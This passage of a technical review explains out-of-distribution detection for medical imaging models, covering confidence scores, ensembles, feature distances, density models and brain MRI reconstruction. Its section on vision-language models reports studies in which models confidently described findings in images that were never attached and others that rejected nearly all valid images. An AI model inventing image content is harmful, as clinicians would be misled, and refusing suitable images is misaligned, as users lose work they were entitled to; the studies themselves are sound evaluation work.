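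Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Developers choose T on held-out images with known labels so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. This corrects overconfidence on familiar images, but the held-out images don't show how the model behaves on unfamiliar ones. In a two-class model, temperature scaling can't improve a softmax detector's AUROC, because it changes the confidences without changing their order. With more classes, the order can change. ODIN, an early detector, uses a very high temperature and also slightly alters the image.

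The energy score also reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax ignores:

energy = −log(sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

Suppose a two-class model gives one image logits of 2 and 0, and another image logits of 12 and 10.

| Score | Logits 2 and 0 | Logits 12 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Entropy | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Maximum softmax probability at T = 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
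| Energy | −2.13 | −12.13 |

Only the energy differs between the two images. Lower energy means that the network found more evidence for its classes overall, so the detector flags images with high energy, here the first one. However, ordinary training doesn't fix the overall size of the logits, because adding 10 to both leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training error, unchanged. Energy helps only if the network gives larger logits to familiar images, which is common but not guaranteed.

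Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, cite earlier work in which energy was more reliable than softmax. They added confidence, energy and feature-based distance scores to a chest X-ray classifier, and the system flagged X-rays of other body parts, which is an easy test. Because a patient can have several findings at once, chest X-ray models often give each finding a separate probability. Low probabilities for every finding may therefore indicate only a normal X-ray, not an out-of-distribution one.

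### Disagreement among several predictions

A deep ensemble can show whether a slightly different network would have given another answer, which a single prediction can't. Developers train several copies of the network from different random starting values and run all of them on each new image. The training labels push the copies towards the same answers on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, so the copies should disagree more often on unfamiliar images.

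Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times with different units switched off, and compare the results.

Several predictions also make it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two networks look at a chest X-ray:

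- If both give pneumonia a probability of 50%, they agree that the image is ambiguous. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it.
- If one gives 95% and the other 5%, each is sure and they contradict each other. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data of the right kind would reduce it.

The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so an average alone can't distinguish them. A measure called mutual information can:

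mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

For the ambiguous film, this is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. For the film on which the networks disagree, it is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. A detector of unfamiliar images should use the second kind of uncertainty, since an ambiguous film can still be in-distribution. But the measure depends on variety among the networks, which usually share a design and a training set, so they can all learn the same misleading cue and agree on a wrong answer.

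Softmax, entropy and energy scores take almost no extra time to compute. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the training, memory and computing of a single network. Dropout needs only one network but often dozens of passes per image, which is slow for a pathology slide with thousands of tiles. Software that outlines organs can also use ensembles or dropout, by checking how well the outlines from different networks or passes match.

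### Training a model to reject images

Developers can also train a model to recognise unsuitable images. The direct way is to add a reject class, just as they can add an "everything else" class to a view classifier. A pneumonia classifier would gain a third output, "neither".

Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and instead penalises confident answers on a set of outliers, which are images that the model should not diagnose:

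total error = usual error on training images + λ × average penalty on outliers

λ sets how much weight outliers get in training. With two classes, the penalty for an outlier is the average of −log p over both classes. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives each class 50%, and rises to 1.52 when the model gives one class 95% and the other 5%. Training therefore pushes the model towards an even split on outliers. Another version trains the model to give outliers higher energy and familiar images lower energy.

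Both methods depend on which outliers the developers choose. If the outliers are wrist X-rays, the network can satisfy the penalty by learning to recognise wrists, and nothing in the training would make it less confident about a chest X-ray that shows an unknown lung disease. Outliers closer to the training data teach finer distinctions, but images of rare diseases are scarce. Unlabelled chest X-rays are plentiful, but some will show the diseases that the model is supposed to diagnose, and training on those as outliers would lower its confidence in correct diagnoses. The choice of outliers can also make a detector look better in tests than it is. A detector trained with wrists and hands as outliers will probably do well on ankles, but that result is weak evidence of how it will do on other kinds of unfamiliar image. Both methods also change the diagnostic model itself, so its developers have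 to check its accuracy again.

### Whether unfamiliar images lower confidence

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested the shared assumption by comparing the same images with and without an artifact. They sorted two public datasets by hand, one of skin lesion photographs, 250 of which include a ruler, and one of breast ultrasound images, 228 of which carry annotations. Neither artifact helps with the diagnosis. They trained two types of network on images without artifacts. The tasks were to separate moles from other skin lesions and to classify the ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant.

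For each of the 478 images with an artifact, Anthony and Kamnitsas made a second version without it. They outlined the ruler or annotation, covered it with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They chose not to use a generative model because it might have introduced a new artifact or changed the true diagnosis. Any difference between the model's outputs for the two versions should then come from the artifact, apart from any effect of small traces left by the editing.

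The model was as confident on some images with artifacts as on ordinary images. Artifacts also made some correct diagnoses wrong and some wrong diagnoses correct. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest two causes. A network learns to associate certain patterns of brightness with a diagnosis, and an artifact may happen to resemble one of them. Networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, also provably give high confidence to inputs far from their training data. The first cause seems more likely here because a ruler changes only part of a photograph.

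The pairs of images show that an artifact can raise confidence, but the detection results are better evidence of how often it does. Anthony and Kamnitsas measured how well maximum softmax probability, entropy, energy, dropout and ensembles separated images with artifacts from held-out images without them. Across both datasets and both types of network, the AUROC ranged from 0.485 to 0.576, so none did much better than guessing. Running the network 100 times with dropout gave almost the same result as running it once. The held-out sets were small, at about 140 skin photographs and 55 ultrasound images, but sampling error is unlikely to have put every score so close to 0.5.

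Anthony and Kamnitsas also tried withholding the answers with the lowest softmax confidence. The remaining answers were more accurate, but the share of images with artifacts barely fell. Of the remaining answers on those images, a larger share was right only because of the artifact. A model filtered this way would look safer in testing and then fail at a clinic where rulers appear beside different kinds of lesion than in the test images.

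Unfamiliar images sometimes do lower a model's confidence, as normal lung tissue did in Zhang and colleagues' study. In Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark, however, video of operations on pigs raised confidence for one instrument. A developer therefore has to test the scores on the kinds of unfamiliar image that the clinic is likely to send.

### Missing, blank and mismatched images in models that answer in words

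General multimodal models, also called vision-language models, take in text and images and reply in words. They don't need a reject class to decline to answer or ask for another image. Users seldom see the probabilities behind a diagnosis, so it matters a great deal whether the model declines.

Models often fail to report that an image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images, in medicine and other subjects, without attaching any image. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported small haemorrhages and fatty deposits in a retinal photograph that did not exist. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most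 models.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five types of medical image, including a skin photograph and a chest X-ray, 200 times per type without attaching an image. Some replies were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease, such as melanoma or heart attack. The test was harsh because the prompt falsely stated that one image was attached. However, hospital software could easily produce the same situation if an upload failed after the program had written the prompt.

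Refusals depend heavily on how the user asks. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 inputs from ten question sets, five of them medical. A quarter of the inputs paired the question with the right image. The rest paired it with another image from the same set, an image from a different set, or a black image. The models first received a plain prompt. In a second test, the prompt also told them to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank.

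Miah and colleagues report wrongly accepted inputs as a share of all inputs, which the table converts to a share of unsuitable inputs. The last column is an upper limit calculated from the remaining errors. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, misclassified 12.2% of all inputs. Unsuitable inputs that it accepted made up 11.5% of all inputs, so the remaining errors made up 0.7%, or at most 3% of the suitable inputs.

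| Model | Unsuitable inputs answered, plain prompt | Unsuitable inputs accepted when asked to classify | Suitable inputs rejected when asked to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | at most 3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% | at most 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | at most 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% | at most 6% |

Asking these four models to check the image first therefore prevented most of their unsupported answers, with few false refusals. The check did not work for Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model that accepted only 12% of unsuitable inputs because it classed nearly everything as unrelated.

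Some of the remaining errors may have been unavoidable. A chest X-ray of the wrong patient can still be used to judge whether the heart is enlarged, and nothing in the image reveals the mix-up. Images from the same set made up a third of the unsuitable inputs, so they can't explain the rates of 76% to 98%, but they could account for most of the 13% to 24%.

Miah and colleagues also built a separate detector that combines the model's own classification with a measure of how well parts of the image match the words of the question. With Claude Opus 4.8, the detector cut the share of unsuitable inputs accepted from 15% to 8%, but by the same calculation as before, the share of suitable inputs rejected may have risen to as much as 22%. On a set of chest X-ray questions it had not trained on, the detector accepted about a third of the unsuitable inputs.

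Smaller tests also indicate that the wording matters. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 200 skin images in which black or blank areas hid the lesion.

 

*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested a vision-language model on photographs in which the lesion was hidden. When asked directly for a diagnosis, the model abstained in 12% of cases and otherwise tended to answer basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. When told to describe the image before diagnosing, it abstained in 72%. Because the lesions were hidden, the test can't show how many good photographs the same instruction would make the model refuse.

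Models seem less likely to refuse a question when it comes from an exam. *JMed48k* (2026) removed the images from Japanese medical licensing questions. GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of them and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, while the other models declined almost none. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a model received only the text of 2,548 chest X-ray questions. It responded to 251 with a request for the image and answered nearly all the rest. In the same study, Gemma-4-26B, a multimodal model, declined 53 of the questions, or about 2%, which gives a rough estimate of the false refusal rate on ordinary images.

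Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those tested, so the rates may have changed, though not necessarily fallen. Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version of a model sometimes invented images more often than an older one.

### Images too degraded to read

A badly degraded image is a harder test than a black one, because it still contains some anatomy. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) distorted brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) until nobody could reliably tell healthy from diseased. On average, the models flagged the poor quality of 19.4% of the MRI scans, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

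How often the models flagged distorted scans depended heavily on the type of distortion and the format of the reply. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none of those with strong rotation. On one set of distorted MRI scans, a later version flagged 62.9% when it could reply freely and 5.1% when it had to use a fixed format. Medical software usually needs a fixed format so that another program can read the answer. Miah and colleagues' results suggest that such a format should include an option for an unsuitable image.

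Cheng and colleagues also tested models on real retinal photographs that were ungradable. MedGemma did best, flagging 78% of them. But its accuracy at detecting diabetic retinopathy fell by 41% on photographs that were flawed yet still readable.

### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

A user can also ask a multimodal model how confident it is, as a percentage. In older models this number was nearly useless. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three models on finding fractures in children's wrist X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong, and GPT-4o's average was also higher when it was wrong.

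Newer models do somewhat better. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases, 20 times each. They compared the confidence stated in the first reply with agreement, the share of the 20 replies that chose the most common answer. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has a higher score than a wrong one.

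| Model | Accuracy of first answer | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, yet its stated confidence was little better than guessing. Agreement worked much better for it but required 20 queries per case. With only 94 cases, most of the figures could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. These were also ordinary teaching cases, so the results don't show what happens to confidence when the image is poor.

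*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 24,894 questions about clean and artificially degraded images. Radiologists set the two levels of degradation so that even the worse one allowed a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points on average across the two levels, and by about 5 points for artifacts such as those from incomplete MRI or CT measurements.

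Liu and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among ten answers to the same question, rather than by asking the model for a percentage. Agreement exceeded accuracy even on clean images, and the gap widened as image quality fell. Repeated answers from one model can therefore all agree and be wrong, as can the answers from an ensemble.

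## Distance and density scores in a network's features

A model can assign high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data, so many detectors use the model's internal features instead of its output. The assumption is that images of the same kind produce similar features. The features of familiar images should therefore gather in one region, or in one region per class, and those of an unfamiliar image should fall outside. Developers run the training images through the trained diagnostic model once, without changing it, and store a description of the region or regions. The detector then measures how far each new image's features lie from them.

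### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance to the average training image is a poor measure, because some features vary widely among ordinary images and others barely vary at all. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Take a network with only two features, and suppose that among the training images of one class, feature 1 has a variance of 9 and feature 2 a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, then:

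squared distance = (shift in feature 1)² ÷ 9 + (shift in feature 2)² ÷ 0.25

An image that differs from the average by 3 in feature 1 has a squared distance of 9 ÷ 9 = 1. An image that differs by 1 in feature 2 has a squared distance of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The smaller difference is more unusual because ordinary images rarely differ that much from the average in feature 2.

Features also tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. An image that is 1 above average in both fits the usual pattern, and its squared distance is 1.1. An image that is 1 above average in one and 1 below in the other breaks the pattern, and its squared distance is 10. The general formula covers both effects:

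D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of the new image's features, and μ is the average of those features for one class. Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and shows how each pair varies together. The detector computes D² for every class and keeps the smallest value, so an image needs to resemble only one class to pass.

The formula needs many training images. With 512 features, Σ has 262,144 entries, and Σ has no inverse if there are fewer images than features. The original version of the method, as Hong and colleagues describe it, therefore uses one matrix for all classes.

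### Nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance treats each class's features as a single oval cloud, but real features may not form one. If half the training images came from one scanner and half from another, their features might form two clouds with a gap between them. The average would lie in the gap, so an image with features near that average would get a distance near zero even though it resembled no training image.

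The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stores the features of every training image. It rescales each image's feature vector to length 1, measures the distance from the new image to every stored one, and uses the distance to the k-th closest as its score. A single stray wrist X-ray in the training data could make similar wrist X-rays look familiar with k = 1, but not with k = 50. Storage and search time grow with the training set. Storing 512 features for each of 100,000 images takes about 200 megabytes.

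### Residual and ViM

A network may compute hundreds of features, but those of familiar images tend to vary mainly along fewer directions. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) measure the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside these directions and call its length the Residual score. For example, if there are three features and the training images vary almost entirely in the first two, an image with the values 4, 3 and 2 has a Residual score of 2.

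The logits may not reveal such a deviation, because a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, and the features can change without changing any of these sums. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that altered images drastically in this way while the classifier's confidence stayed high.

The Residual score has the opposite weakness, because it takes no account of which class an image resembles. ViM combines it with the logits by adding an imaginary class for unfamiliar images:

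virtual logit = α × residual

ViM = exp(virtual logit) ÷ (exp(virtual logit) + sum of exp(logit) over the real classes)

The constant α is the average highest logit of the training images divided by their average residual. It puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones. If those averages are 10 and 2, α is 5. An image with logits of 10 and 2 and a residual of 2 has a virtual logit of 10 and a ViM score of 0.50. With the same logits and a residual of 3, the virtual logit is 15 and the score is 0.99. The softmax and energy scores would be the same for both images. ViM ranks images by the sum of the virtual logit and the energy.

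| Score | What the developer stores | What the detector computes for a new image |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | An average for each class and a covariance matrix | Distance to the closest class average, adjusted for normal variation |
| Nearest neighbour | Features of every training image | Distance to the k-th closest training image |
| Residual | The main directions of variation | Length of the part outside those directions |
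| ViM | The main directions and α | Probability of the imaginary class |

### Which layer to measure

All these scores depend on which layer the features come from. Early layers respond to edges, texture and brightness, while late layers respond to whatever distinguishes the diagnoses. Training doesn't require the late layers to preserve anything else, so a mark unrelated to the diagnosis may have little effect on their features. Even so, many detectors use the last hidden layer, just before the logits.

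Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested the choice of layer on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained a network to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, pasted a grey square or a white ring onto held-out X-rays, and measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. The squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers and hard to detect in the last hidden layer, while the rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. Tuning a weighted combination of layers to detect one artifact made the other harder to detect.

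They then tested real differences between films. They inspected half of the frontal films in CheXpert by hand for pacemakers and other devices, and trained networks on films without devices to detect fluid around the lungs. One test used films with pacemakers as OOD images. The other trained the network only on men's films and used women's films as OOD images. The table gives the AUROC for one of the two network types they used.

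| Where they measured the distance | Pacemakers | Women's films |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| All layers, equally weighted | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| All layers except the last hidden one | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single point in the network | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Dropping the last hidden layer gained 6 to 7 points. The best layer differed between tests, and Anthony and Kamnitsas identified it from the results on the OOD images. The last row is therefore an upper bound, since a clinic can't choose a layer this way for an artifact that nobody has seen yet.

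They therefore suggest running separate detectors at four depths and flagging an image if any of them exceeds its threshold. On the two tests together, this gave a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted combination. They again tuned the thresholds on the OOD images. Extra detectors also add false alarms. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of good images, together they flag 19%.

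### Reducing the number of features

Networks that outline organs produce far more features than classifiers do, which can make the Mahalanobis distance useless. Woodland, Patel and colleagues show this in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), using models that outline the liver on MRI and CT. They labelled a scan "OOD" if the model's outline had a Dice score below 95%, or below 80% for one model, so they were in effect testing whether distance predicts a poor outline.

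The first model was trained on 337 MRI scans. Inverting the covariance matrix of its features took about 2.6 hours, and the result filled 75.5 gigabytes, which implies roughly 100,000 features. The distances were also meaningless. Training scans averaged about 1,200, while new scans averaged about 1.5 billion, whether the model outlined them well or badly. This is probably because 337 scans can vary in at most 336 independent directions. The estimated variance in every other direction is practically zero, and dividing by it makes any new scan look extremely distant.

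Woodland and colleagues then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with a smaller set of combinations along which the training scans vary most. With 256 combinations, the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.93 and the computing time fell to about three seconds. Averaging neighbouring features, the usual shortcut, gave an AUROC of 0.82. The table also shows the results for three other models.

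| Model | Poor outlines in the test | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis after PCA | Nearest neighbour, all features | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, first model | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| MRI, second model | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| MRI, third model | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| CT | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

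The nearest-neighbour score worked much better with the full set of features and took only a fraction of a second per scan. This suggests that the problem was the covariance matrix rather than the features.

The number of PCA components and the value of k were chosen because they worked best on the test scans, which inflates the reported results. The third model produced only three good outlines, so its AUROC of 0.96 depends on how those three scans ranked. Neither distance worked well on CT, perhaps because the 2,840 training scans already included stents, needles and surgical clips, so few test scans were unusual.

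Distance also measured something other than the quality of the outline. In the first test, the six scans with especially high distances all came from one patient, who had a large tumour and was missing part of the liver. The quality of the outlines varied widely among these scans.

### Density models and the likelihood problem

Unlike a distance score, a density model learns how common each kind of image is. It gives every image a likelihood, which should be high where training images are plentiful and low elsewhere. *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a clinic might use such a model to keep images with a low enough likelihood from reaching the diagnostic software.

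A normalizing flow is a density model that transforms an image x into a list of numbers z of the same size, through steps that it can reverse exactly. Training adjusts the steps until the z values of the training images follow a standard bell curve. The likelihood of an image is then:

log-likelihood of x = log-density of z + log of the stretching factor

The stretching factor corrects for how much the transformation spreads the images out. In one dimension, if the training values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the flow must double all distances to give them a standard deviation of 1. The density at the centre of the training values is then 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, because they are packed twice as tightly as the transformed values.

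A variational autoencoder (VAE) estimates an image's likelihood using an encoder, which compresses the image into a short code, and a decoder, which predicts every pixel from the code. The estimate is high if the predictions are accurate and the code is ordinary.

Both kinds of model can fail badly when they work on pixels. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, and the new photographs averaged 3.46. A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. VAEs had the same problem, and averaging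 five flows did not help.

Part of the explanation is that the centre of a distribution has the highest density even if few examples lie there. The house numbers had about the same average pixel values as the training photographs but varied less, so they lay closer to the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues found that making an image greyer raised its likelihood, and that images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. A detector based on likelihood might therefore score a washed-out X-ray as more typical than a good one.

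Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, identify another cause. The flows they examined had mostly learned to predict pixels from their neighbours. This works on almost any image with smooth areas, so training raises the likelihood of unfamiliar images too. The flows did learn to give one set of images a high likelihood and another a low one when the researchers explicitly trained them to.

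### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, keep the VAE but change the question. Instead of using the likelihood itself, their detector measures how much the likelihood would improve if the model could adapt to the image:

1. The encoder produces a code for the new image, and the detector estimates the image's log-likelihood.
2. The detector holds the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoding step by step to make this one image as likely as possible.
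3. It subtracts the original log-likelihood from the improved one. The difference is the likelihood regret.

A familiar image should gain little, and an unfamiliar one more, because the encoder learned to produce good codes for familiar images. The decoder stays fixed because a model that could adapt completely would fit any single image almost perfectly.

In a test with clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar ones, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.165, far worse than guessing, while likelihood regret reached 0.999. With animals and vehicles against house numbers, likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 0.161 to 0.876. However, likelihood regret requires a small optimisation for every new image.

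Simon and Briassouli (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation with β-VAE and Likelihood Regret*, apply the method to 3D medical scans. They compute separate scores for the scan and the outline of the organ, because the outlines in a dataset can also be corrupted. They report excellent results for large shifts and competitive results for very small ones.

### Flows that work on features

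Another remedy is to train the flow on a network's features, which carry more information about what the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with three sets of everyday images. Flows trained on the features of faces or of house numbers detected the other two sets almost perfectly. A flow trained on the features of animals and vehicles had an AUROC of 73% for house numbers, which is modest but better than guessing.

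Lotfi and colleagues built a medical detector on this principle in 2025. It takes features from all five stages of a trained classifier, averages each feature over the image, and joins the averages into one vector, which it scales to length 1. A normalizing flow then learns the density of these vectors. The classifier stays frozen, so hospitals could add the detector to an approved product without retraining its diagnostic model.

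The harder test used a classifier that grades adult brain tumours on T1-weighted MRI. The familiar test scans included 80 from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Overall AUROC was 84.6%, compared with 80.7% for ViM, but it varied greatly with the type of shift.

| Type of shift | Examples | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Another organ | Abdomen, lower spine | 100% |
| Another imaging technique | CT, other types of MRI | 94.4% |
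| Simulated faults | Motion, noise, low resolution | 91.0% |
| Other patients | Children, adults in sub-Saharan Africa | 70.3% |
| Another diagnosis | Stroke, multiple sclerosis, healthy brain | 68.4% |

The detector performed below its average on some types of scan. It caught every scan with simulated motion, ghosting or noise, but its AUROC was only 61.6% for low resolution and 59.0% for stroke. The stroke result may overstate how well it detects stroke, because the stroke scans came from a different dataset and the detector could have reacted to differences in how they were made.

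On small abdominal CT slices, the detector had an AUROC of 100% for skin, retina, blood and tissue images. Those images are normally in colour, unlike CT, so the test was easy. For CT slices of the same organs in the other two planes, the AUROC was 78% and 86%.

In ablation tests by Lotfi and colleagues, features from all five stages of the network gave the best overall result, but the last two stages alone did better for other patients and other diagnoses. The team trained the flow only on familiar images but used some unfamiliar ones, such as breast ultrasound, to decide which version to keep. A hospital would need suitable unfamiliar images of its own to repeat that step.

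### Image-text models as detectors

A model trained on both images and text can compare an image with the names of the known diseases, as Kahya and colleagues' ZIO partly does for pathology slides. Ju, Zhou and colleagues tested this approach in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (MICCAI 2025). Their baseline is the maximum softmax probability, computed from the image's similarity to a phrase for each known class instead of from logits.

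They used three medical fields, with up to 300 images in each group:

- Retina: the known classes were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy. The unseen diseases were glaucoma and macular degeneration, and ultra-widefield photographs supplied the covariate shift.
- Chest X-ray: the known classes were normal lungs and pneumonia. The unseen disease was COVID-19 pneumonia, and CT images supplied the covariate shift.
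- Pathology: the known classes were benign lung tissue and adenocarcinoma. The unseen disease was squamous cell carcinoma, and colon tissue supplied the covariate shift.

A set of everyday photographs served as far-OOD images. Ju and colleagues also tried more detailed phrases, written by ChatGPT-4o, that mention signs of a disease, such as small bulges in the retina's blood vessels. The table gives AUROC for the best-performing diagnostic model in each field.

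| Field and wording | Unseen disease | Covariate shift | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, class names | 53.9% | 42.4% | 76.4% |
| Retina, richer phrases | 66.7% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| Chest X-ray, class names | 53.7% | 75.9% | 62.9% |
| Chest X-ray, richer phrases | 71.1% | 82.5% | 35.1% |
| Pathology, class names | 55.9% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
| Pathology, richer phrases | 63.0% | 37.5% | 59.3% |

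When given only class names, the models were barely better than chance at detecting unseen diseases. Richer phrases helped in all three fields, and further training on 50 images per class raised their scores to between 70% and 78%. But the richer phrases made the X-ray model worse at rejecting everyday photographs, with an AUROC well below 50%. Ju and colleagues found that some medical models assign nearly all such photographs to one class with high confidence. A general image-text model detected the photographs with an AUROC above 99% in every field, but it could not reliably make the diagnoses. It might therefore be better for a hospital to use a separate model to screen out unrelated images.

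*DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) combines image-text and image-only evidence in one detector for endoscopy. One branch compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of normal [class name]". The other computes a Mahalanobis distance using only the image features. The detector puts both scores on the same scale and adds them, giving the distance a weight between 1 and 3.

The detector was tested on two public datasets, with normal findings and landmarks treated as familiar and everything else as OOD. The OOD images came from five classes showing disease or polyp removal in Kvasir-v2 and 16 classes showing disease or treatment in GastroVision. The table gives the detector's AUROC with the better of two image networks.

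| Dataset | Text branch only | Distance branch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-v2 | 92.3% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| GastroVision | 82.1% | 82.5% | 85.8% |

The two branches apparently catch somewhat different images, since the combination beat either one alone. The gain is uncertain because Yue and colleagues describe no separate images for choosing the weight. On GastroVision, AUROC rose by about 4 points over the best earlier method. The paper's headline improvement of 24.84% refers instead to the share of abnormal (OOD) images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. That share fell from 76.7% to 51.9%, so more than half of the abnormal images would still pass.

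Both datasets test only semantic shift, and the shift is unusual because every in-distribution image is normal. The detector is therefore in effect detecting disease. A diagnostic model trained to recognize several diseases needs a detector that accepts images of those diseases and flags a new one, which is a harder task.

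## Reconstruction-based anomaly detection in brain MRI

In brain MRI, many researchers train detectors only on healthy scans and treat any departure from them as possible disease. Most of these detectors use a network to reconstruct a patient's scan, subtract the reconstruction from the original, and treat what remains as abnormal. This gives a map of where the scan is unusual, which a single distance or likelihood can't provide. Training doesn't require outlined lesions, so in principle the method can find diseases that its developers did not anticipate.

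### From a scan to a map and a score

The simplest network for this purpose is an autoencoder, which compresses a slice x into a short code and rebuilds it as x̂. Training reduces the difference between the two. Since the network has only learned to encode healthy tissue, it should redraw a tumour as healthy tissue too. The residual at each pixel is:

r = |x − x̂|

If a tumour pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the network redraws it at 0.5, the residual is 0.4.

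A raw residual map also contains many small errors, especially at the edge of the brain and along its folds, which differ from person to person. Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020), in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, used these steps to turn the map into a mask of abnormal areas:

1. Remove residuals outside the brain and in a thin strip along its edge.
2. For multiple sclerosis (MS), whose lesions are bright on the scans they used, keep only the places where the original is brighter than the reconstruction.
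3. Stack the slices into a volume and replace each value with the median of the 5 × 5 × 5 block around it, which removes isolated errors.
4. Mark every voxel (a pixel in 3D) above a threshold.
5. Delete marked regions smaller than 8 voxels.

To accept or reject a whole image, a detector needs a single score, and the obvious choice, the mean residual, hides small lesions, just as averaging over tiles can hide a small tumour on a pathology slide. Take a slice of 10,000 pixels that all have a residual of 0.05, then give 100 of them a lesion with a residual of 0.4:

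(9,900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.4) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0535

The lesion's residual is eight times that of the background, but it raises the mean by only 7%.

Some detectors add up the values in the map instead, as *A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) does. In the example, the sum is 535 with the lesion and 500 without it, but a healthy slice with 7% more brain would also score 535. In *MIRTO*, a protocol for testing these detectors, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) warn that slice scores favor any map that tracks how much brain a slice contains.

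A third option is to average only the highest 1% of residuals, which would raise the score in the example from 0.05 to 0.4. In a real scan, however, the highest 1% of residuals in a healthy slice come from folds and vessels that the model reconstructs badly, so a faint lesion may still not stand out.

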